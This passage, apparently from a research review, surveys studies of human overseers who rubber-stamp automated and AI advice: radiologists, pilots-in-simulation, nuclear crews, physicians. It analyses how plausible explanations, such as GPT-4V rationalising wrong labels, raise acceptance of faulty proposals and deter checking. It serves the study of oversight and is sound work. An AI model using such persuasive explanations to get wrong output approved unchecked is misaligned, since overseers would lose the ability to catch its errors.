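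All three tools were opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only the lung radiologists regularly used theirs. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call "AI interrogation practices", the work radiologists do to relate the AI's result to their own findings.

Radiologists checked a possible lung nodule by zooming in on the marked spot, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. Scrolling helped them tell a nodule, which stops abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice. One radiologist examined three spots that the AI had marked and he had not. He never learned why the AI had marked them, but he could check whether a nodule was there, and he accepted two and rejected the third.

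The other radiologists had less information for judging the AI's estimates. The bone-age tool might report 11 years and 8 months, while their textbook had one reference image for each year. They could only look at the X-ray and the book again, and they could not tell which bones the AI had relied on. Software that would highlight the relevant parts of the X-ray existed, but the hospital had not installed it.

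The breast radiologists could inspect the marked areas, but they saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool also marked many harmless spots, and after years of such results they thought further checking was a waste of time. The lung radiologists were busy too, but they worried about missing nodules and had seen the AI find some they had overlooked.

The three departments had different tasks, tools and images, so this comparison cannot establish which difference mattered most. It does suggest that overseers don't need to know the reasons behind a result if it points to something they can check and checking has been worth the effort before.

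AI has since become much more common in radiology, but the tension remains. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the radiology society RSNA, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure anyone's accuracy, so their study does not show that the lung radiologists were better overseers than the others. They also say it is unclear whether ignoring the breast tool harmed patients. If nearly all of its extra marks were harmless, dismissing them quickly may have been sensible, although a single missed cancer could outweigh a great deal of saved time.

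In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the AI had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images a week later and judged the area benign. The AI may have been right, and following it would have spared the patient a second visit. But the evidence that it was right is another radiologist's opinion, which only the patient's later health could confirm.

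## How wrong advice comes to be accepted without checking

The breast radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had learned to dismiss their AI tool after years of false alarms. A system that is nearly always right instead encourages people to accept its advice without checking. Researchers call it automation complacency when people monitor such a system too little, and automation bias when they follow its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves.

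### How checking falls away

An overseer who checks a system's first outputs and finds them correct tends to check fewer of the later ones and spend the time saved on other work. When the system eventually makes a mistake, the overseer is busy with that work, or glances at the output without making the comparison that would reveal the mistake.

Checking less can be a reasonable response to a good record. Suppose a check takes k minutes and has a chance H of catching a fault, and a fault that gets through costs L minutes of repair work. If q is the share of outputs that are faulty, a check is worth the time only when

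q × H × L > k

If a check takes one minute and catches 80 percent of faults, and a missed fault wastes 100 minutes, checking saves time only when more than 1.25 percent of outputs are faulty. An overseer who has seen several hundred correct outputs may well believe the share is lower than that.

But an overseer who checks less also learns less about the error rate. If 10 of 500 outputs are faulty, checking them all would find about eight of the faults. Checking one in ten at random would find fewer than one on average, and 43 percent of the time it would find none. Having found no faults in a long run, the overseer might check even less, although the 2 percent error rate in this example is high enough to justify checking everything.

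In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An AI's good record may therefore not be enough to make an overseer complacent unless other work also competes for the overseer's attention.

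### Wrong directives and missed events

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. When the recommendation is a plan, an error of commission means approving a plan that should have been rejected. An error of omission may never reach the approval stage, because the overseer doesn't know there is anything to decide.

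*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

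Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
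| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong directives, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or the map. The task involved no unfamiliar method, since all the students had been trained to read the instruments and the aid only reported its readings of them.

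Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, the aided group did better than the unaided one. The abstract describes the unaided group as outperforming the aided one, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the rest. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have started to reduce the total number of correct responses once it was wrong on about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a real cockpit one missed warning could matter more than many button presses made on time.

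Students who made more errors of either kind tended to agree that the aid improved their accuracy and let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map. They answered these questions after the flights, so this belief may have led them to rely on the aid, or they may simply have been describing how they had relied on it.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several safeguards on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen directive made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong directives (2.59 of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

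The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, which could again divert their attention. The pairs shared one screen and one set of controls, so the finding is weak evidence about arrangements in which two people must confirm a result separately, as the EU requires for remote biometric identification.

### Nuclear plants and other control rooms

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring came largely from process plants, but experiments with plant operators are much harder to arrange than experiments with students. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used novices in three large experiments on common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator.

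The main prediction researchers have tested in this area is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the prediction that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works as intended, but that people who have relied on more of it do worse when it fails. The prediction rests on a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which contained little evidence from real operators in complex settings.

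Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect, which predicts that more automation makes operators worse at dealing with failures and reduces their situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator. With more automation, the crews were no worse at dealing with failures, and their situation awareness improved.

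Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their objection has some force, because the expected reduction in workload did not appear either. If extra automation did not relieve the crews of much work, they had little reason to turn their attention elsewhere, and the later steps towards a missed fault might never have begun. The objection does not explain the crews' better situation awareness as easily. That result suggests that automation can sometimes help experts follow a process instead of making them less aware of it.

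None of this concerns AI that recommends a course of action using a method the operators cannot follow. Power-grid control rooms have only begun to use such recommendations. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a conventional dashboard with a conversational system based on a language model as decision support for industrial tasks. But the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each system in future, and did not measure whether they accepted wrong recommendations.

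The evidence on control rooms is therefore thin, and the best of it does not show the pattern that Skitka and colleagues found in students. Experienced crews may be less prone to complacency, or the simulator may not have created the conditions for it. Radiology offers better evidence on whether expertise protects people, because researchers can give specialists many cases and know the right answer to each.

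### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

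| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The study's lead author, Thomas Dratsch, called it surprising there that even they were adversely affected.

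At every level of experience, the radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The experienced readers were therefore no more suspicious of the AI in general, but they were better at telling its wrong suggestions from its correct ones. Their figures imply a d′ of at least 0.8, while the minimum for the inexperienced readers is about zero. (These are minimums because a reader could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.) Inexperienced readers would have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

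The drop from 82.3 to 45.5 percent reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones. The two effects can't be separated because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no record of how well these radiologists would have done alone. If the very experienced readers would have been right 60 percent of the time without advice, wrong suggestions would account for only about 15 of the 37 percentage points.

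The experiment also followed the sequence that leads to complacency, beginning with ten correct suggestions that gave the system credibility. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and that the figures do not transfer directly to practice. Users might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, but they have fewer reasons to stay alert when a tool is rarely wrong.

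### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied advice from a real commercial AI product. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first examined 60 cases without the AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more on a 100-point scale of suspicion.

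The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. The AI failed to mark 14 of the 40 cancers and marked harmless areas in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Median reader correct without AI | Median reader correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI did not mark | 71% | 39% |
| Harmless areas the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

When the AI missed a cancer, readers who could often find it without the AI tended to miss it too. This error of omission is worrying because nothing on the screen prompts them to look again.

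Readers also looked around less on these cases, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second compared with 0.47 without the AI. The fixation rate fell by about 6 percent, while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. Less looking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, unless the missing fixations were the important ones. Some readers may have seen a suspicious area and decided it was probably harmless because the AI had not marked it.

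Readers became better at dismissing harmless areas when the AI wrongly marked them, which does not fit the idea that people simply follow whatever the AI indicates. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent. Six of the ten readers called for further tests when they read it without the AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

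A general shift towards calling cases normal in the second round could also partly explain both changes. The unaided reading always came first, so the researchers could not separate the AI's effect from that of rereading the cases. The larger change was on the missed cancers, as automation bias would predict, but ten readers and 60 unusual cases do not allow a precise estimate of the AI's contribution.

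Directing attention is also how such tools help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. But the same shift is harmful when the cancer lies outside the marked areas, so the tool's net benefit depends on how often it misses a cancer that the reader would have found alone.

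### When following the advice hides its faults

Radiologists in these experiments did not learn the right answers as they went along. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback would correct people's trust in a faulty system, using two online experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the second experiment, the drug did not work at all.

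| | Working drug, "high sensitivity" | Working drug, "low sensitivity" | Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | Useless drug, "low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients the physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug's effectiveness, out of 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
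| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians could have discovered the mistake by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group. But following the AI's advice made that comparison harder. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to judge how such patients do without the drug.

The physicians' decisions also produced results that seemed to support the AI. At the treatment rates in the table, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. The difference arises only because the physicians gave the second group less of a drug that worked. Someone who looked only at which group did better would conclude that the classification was right.

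This explains less in the second experiment, where the two groups recovered equally often. Physicians left most of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw them recover as often as the treated ones, yet still rated the drug as moderately effective. They may have counted recoveries after treatment without considering how many of those patients would have recovered anyway. On average, they would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and 8 in the other. Physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug as more effective, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

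A patient's label would probably have had a similar effect if it had come from a person. The researchers had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025, without describing the classification as the work of an AI. The physicians had no history, test results or knowledge of the disease, and the researchers took the participants' word that they were physicians. Doctors in practice would have more information, but they would also wait much longer for feedback and would seldom see 60 comparable patients in one sitting.

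In the first experiment, neither the physicians' reported attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug. The reliability ratings averaged 3.65 out of 5, although the system had no predictive value.

### Distrusting the AI and following it anyway

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, examined the gap between what physicians say about advice and what they do with it. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training. Each physician diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but a randomly chosen half of the physicians believed it came from an AI, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

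Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The label affected their ratings roughly half as much as the accuracy of the advice did, but it had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. They misdiagnosed cases much more often after inaccurate advice, whichever source the label named.

| Diagnoses in the two cases with inaccurate advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
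|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One wrong | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Neither wrong | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Two cases are too few to justify the labels Gaube and colleagues use, "susceptible" for physicians in the top row and "critical" for those in the bottom row. If every radiologist had the same 50 percent chance of being wrong on each case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get neither wrong, which is close to what happened. Wrong advice often went uncorrected, but the figures don't show that some radiologists are naturally gullible. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without advice, so some of these errors would have occurred anyway.

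Each physician saw only one of the two labels, so the experiment can compare groups but can't show whether any individual thought poorly of the AI's advice and then followed it. Still, radiologists as a group thought less of advice labeled as coming from an AI, but were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. This could have several explanations.

Distrusting a source does not give a person a different answer. After a physician reads that an X-ray shows pneumonia, for example, signs of pneumonia become easier to notice and other diagnoses may never come to mind. Gaube and colleagues suggest this kind of anchoring as an explanation for why physicians accepted wrong advice. The advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Even a physician who doubted the AI would have had to search those areas of the image to find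 it.

People can also accept advice they distrust, because they may still think it more likely to be right than wrong. The students in Skitka's first experiment thought their aid was right about 81 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. Believing that the aid is wrong one time in five is a good reason to check it, but someone who doesn't check will do better by following it than by doing the opposite.

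So aversion can lower an overseer's opinion of a system without lowering it enough to change any decision, and a person who complains about the system may still rubber-stamp its output. When people choose in advance between an algorithm and their own forecasts, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, a small loss of confidence can tip the choice. The same loss matters less when the advice is already on the screen and rejecting it means working out an alternative.

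The physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong, so some of them sensed the problem but did not act on it. The only way to act on it in the experiment was to change the diagnosis. In a hospital they could have asked a colleague or ordered another scan.

### Whether unfamiliarity makes people accept more

People in all of these experiments rubber-stamped wrong advice even though no unfamiliar method was involved. The students could read the gauges, and the radiologists were assigning categories they use at work. Other conditions were enough to produce rubber-stamping, and the evidence is better for some of them than for others.

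There is good evidence that a high workload makes people more likely to accept advice without checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. In MUFASA, air traffic controllers accepted more advisories when traffic was complex, but all of that advice was sound, so the result doesn't show that they would have accepted wrong advice.

A record of good advice probably also makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, though the mammography experiment does not isolate this effect, because every radiologist began with the same ten correct suggestions. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which over-reliance grew as people used an AI that recommended complete decisions. The same trend appeared when people had short sessions spread over a longer period, so tiredness from long sessions is unlikely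 to be the only cause. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another face a similar risk.

Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants looked at images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, about the same as the 13.4 for all participants. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for students and 4.8 for all participants. Students were about as willing as others to learn from good advice but worse at recognising bad advice. The very experienced mammogram readers differed from their junior colleagues in the same way.

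An unfamiliar method can put even an expert partly in the position of a novice. An overseer who does not know how a plan works has fewer ways to find its faults, and may need much longer to use them. In the checking formula, H falls and k rises, so fewer checks seem worthwhile. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* describes two studies that support this indirectly. People often relied on the AI appropriately for easy decisions but over-relied on it much more for difficult ones. However, the researchers varied the difficulty of the decisions, and a difficult decision can involve a familiar method.

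The direct evidence on unfamiliar proposals is mixed. MUFASA's controllers, who had their own solutions, were less willing to accept a colleague's. Reviewers in the medical school competition, who probably had no alternative of their own, were more generous to proposals from distant specialties.

This suggests that overseers resist an unfamiliar plan when they already have a preferred answer and accept it without checking when they have none. That would explain how unfamiliarity can be associated with both errors, but it is an inference from experiments on very different tasks. A direct test would give overseers both sound and faulty plans, built from familiar and unfamiliar methods, while keeping the workload, the system's record and the effort of checking the same.

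Keeping the effort of checking the same may be the hardest part, since familiar methods are usually easier to check. But people can still check some unfamiliar methods. The lung radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study, for example, could check their tool's results without knowing the reasons for them.

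## What explanations do to approval

Explanations are the usual remedy for an unfamiliar method, but they work only if the reasons tend to look worse when the AI system is wrong. A doctor who cannot follow how a system reached a diagnosis, for example, can use the reasons it displays to decide whether to approve the diagnosis. Often the reasons look no worse when the system is wrong, and then an explanation can make a faulty proposal easier to approve.

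### Kinds of explanation

Experiments on approval mostly use four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Melanoma, 92 percent" | Whether such scores have matched the system's past results |
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that most influenced the result | Whether those parts contain anything relevant |
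| Similar cases | Past cases with the same diagnosis | Whether the present case resembles them |
| Written reasons | Sentences or a list of features that support the result | Whether the case has those features |

All of these kinds of explanation can mislead. A system may report 90 percent confidence in answers that are right far less often. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* reports that heat maps can be noisy and can change substantially after a small change to the image, and it warns against treating any such display as proof of reliability. A display of similar cases may include only those that support the system's answer. A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any conclusion.

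Some explanations help an overseer check a proposal, while others only make it more convincing. A radiologist can use a circle around a spot on a scan to see where to look. If the explanation is only that the scan "shows worrying features", the radiologist has nothing to look for but may still feel reassured.

### When a check is worth making

The rule that a check must save more than it costs also shows how an explanation can discourage checking. For a single plan, the share of faulty outputs in that rule becomes 1 − p, where p is the chance, in the overseer's judgement, that the plan is sound:

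k < (1 − p) × H × L

Suppose a check costs 3, a faulty plan loses 100, and the check has a .5 chance of finding a fault if there is one. If the overseer thinks the plan has a .90 chance of being sound, the check saves 5 on average, so the overseer makes it. If a fluent explanation raises that estimate to .98, the check saves only 1 on average, and the overseer approves the plan unchecked. If the explanation also cut the cost of the check to 0.5, the overseer would still check the plan.

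Checking less can be the right choice. If 98 of 100 such plans are sound, approving them all unchecked loses 200, while checking them all loses 400, made up of 300 for the checking and 100 for the one faulty plan that still gets through. But if only 90 are sound, approving them all unchecked loses 1,000 and checking them all loses 800. The overseer therefore needs to know whether a good explanation is evidence of a good plan.

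Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

odds after = odds before × (share of sound plans with such an explanation / share of faulty plans with one)

If an explanation raises p, the overseer's probability that a plan is sound, from .90 to .98, the odds rise from 9:1 to 49:1. That increase is justified only if sound plans come with such an explanation about 5.4 times as often as faulty ones. If a system can produce equally good reasons for anything it proposes, the ratio is 1 and p should stay at .90.

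For an overseer inclined to reject a strange plan, a check is useful because it might show that the plan is sound. If S is the chance that it does so for a sound plan, B is the benefit of carrying out such a plan, and the check never clears a faulty one, the check is worth making when k < p × S × B. With S at .5, B at 40 and k at 3, an overseer who gives the plan a 10 percent chance of being sound (p = .10) expects to gain only 2 from the check and won't make it. If an explanation raises p to .30, the expected gain rises to 6 and the check is worth making. A merely convincing explanation can therefore lead this overseer to check the plan, even though it can stop an overseer who is inclined to approve from checking.

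### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar cost-benefit account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

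The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50). It made no clear difference in the smaller ones, which took less effort to solve. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route but did not reduce over-reliance at any maze size, presumably because they were laborious to trace. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, as the model predicts when more is at stake.

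In the version that made errors easiest to see, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But a system that can mark its own illegal moves could avoid making them, so few real systems will offer an explanation like this. Even the ordinary highlighting was unusually informative, since every wrong answer came with a visible error.

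A route through a maze can also be much easier to check than to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone deciding whether a short review is favourable saves little time by studying which words influenced the AI.

### When right and wrong advice both become more convincing

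*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 1,626 participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from law school admission tests. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would not be the best policy. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation.

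People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations produced no detectable further improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time when they saw the AI's confidence score, and 88 percent when the display also highlighted the words behind its answer. On both beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

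The law questions show how this can happen. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for them, so a researcher condensed explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. Readers could not tell the two apart by style, so they had to work through the logic, which was the original task.

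Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5 percentage points better than those who saw only the confidence score. The AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and came to rely on the AI less.

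When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers also tried showing the evidence for both its first and second choices. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to find the right answer after they began to doubt the AI's.

The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, including their trust in wrong recommendations.

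### Written reasons and the general public

Xu and colleagues compared all four kinds of explanation in a skin-diagnosis study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of each person's photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

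The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's prediction. Every display included a prediction, and the simplest added only a confidence score.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

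(The news site DHInsights, in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same figures from the published version for written reasons and for the loss with a bare prediction.)

The kinds of explanation that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. For each kind, the loss was between 1.5 and 1.7 times the gain. This is roughly the pattern to expect if explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer (a shift in c) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′). The extra loss from written reasons, compared with the confidence score alone, was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy were not.

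Written reasons still led to the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people's behaviour stayed the same, written reasons would beat a bare prediction until the AI was wrong about 42 percent of the time. A developer who measured only overall accuracy might therefore choose the explanation that made people defer most. That could be reasonable where all errors are equally serious, because people were right 75.8 percent of the time with the AI's help but would have been right 83.3 percent of the time by always accepting its answer. In skin cancer, though, a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

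An image classifier labelled each photograph. The researchers then gave the photograph and the label to GPT-4V, a separate language model that can process images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. It explained wrong labels as well as right ones. In one case the classifier had labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match.

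Xu and colleagues found that the written reasons rarely included invented features. More often, they included features that were only partly present or hard to see. A careful reader could therefore check each statement, find it more or less true, and still accept a wrong diagnosis, because the label had determined which features appeared in the explanation.

The most persuasive explanations were not necessarily the best ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heat maps and similar cases was most noticeable among explanations with low ratings. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague statement is harder to contradict and offers less to check.

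### Why physicians responded differently

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Working alone, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5 percent of the time. The AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points, and its wrong predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy.

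For physicians, written reasons were the least helpful kind of explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 with a bare prediction, although the difference could be due to chance. But written reasons seemed to help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was .49 with written reasons and .08 without the AI. That could be valuable in practice, because a doctor who feels unsure can ask a colleague.

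Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to the AI's errors, but the experiment was poorly suited to showing this. The physicians were right only 11.5 percent of the time to begin with, so the AI's errors could not lower their accuracy much. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician abandons a wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis, even though that is over-reliance too.

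The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about four times in five, but with its help they ranked the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time. They included it among their three answers about 60 percent of the time, which means many of them listed the AI's suggestion but ranked another diagnosis higher. They may have seemed resilient partly because they relied too little on the AI.

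The researchers also recruited 320 medical students to compare levels of experience on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong, and found more such participants among the students than among the physicians. Xu attributes this difference to expertise. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, he says that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

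This is plausible, and it fits the mammography experiments, in which senior radiologists were better at rejecting wrong suggestions. But the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Someone with an 11.5 percent chance of diagnosing any one case correctly would get two cases wrong 78 percent of the time without any influence from the AI, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had done worse on their own, because people who do worse alone are more likely to receive the label whether or not they follow the AI.

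### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some participants in both experiments gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer from the start and later reconsidered the case without it. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

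The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, for those who received written reasons. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in doctors' expertise. However, the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points amounts to three or four physicians.

Some evidence also favours giving advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors received them before forming their own hypotheses, but did little afterwards. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, for better or worse. The better order would then depend on how often the AI is right about cases that the doctor would get wrong.

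### Whether more reasoning helps experts

Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

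Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps doctors find errors in the AI's advice. Their figures for wrong advice do not clearly support this:

| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Wrong advice followed, when the explanation was wrong too |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

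Radiologists followed wrong AI advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it came with almost no explanation. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from the AI being right more often when the researchers asked it to reason in steps. When they looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Few cases met that condition, so a modest benefit remains possible.

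The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it resembles the way doctors normally reason about a difficult case. A list may seem complete, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest, and a doctor may then stop looking for other diagnoses. A familiar format therefore does not guarantee that an explanation will help its reader find mistakes. But there were only 20 cases, and the AI was wrong about seven of them in this format, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

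Explanations written in a specialist's own terms produce better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists judge 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 79.9 percent with a plain AI and 82.7 percent with one that explained its answers in detailed dermatological terms. The gain was about one more correct image for every two dermatologists. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

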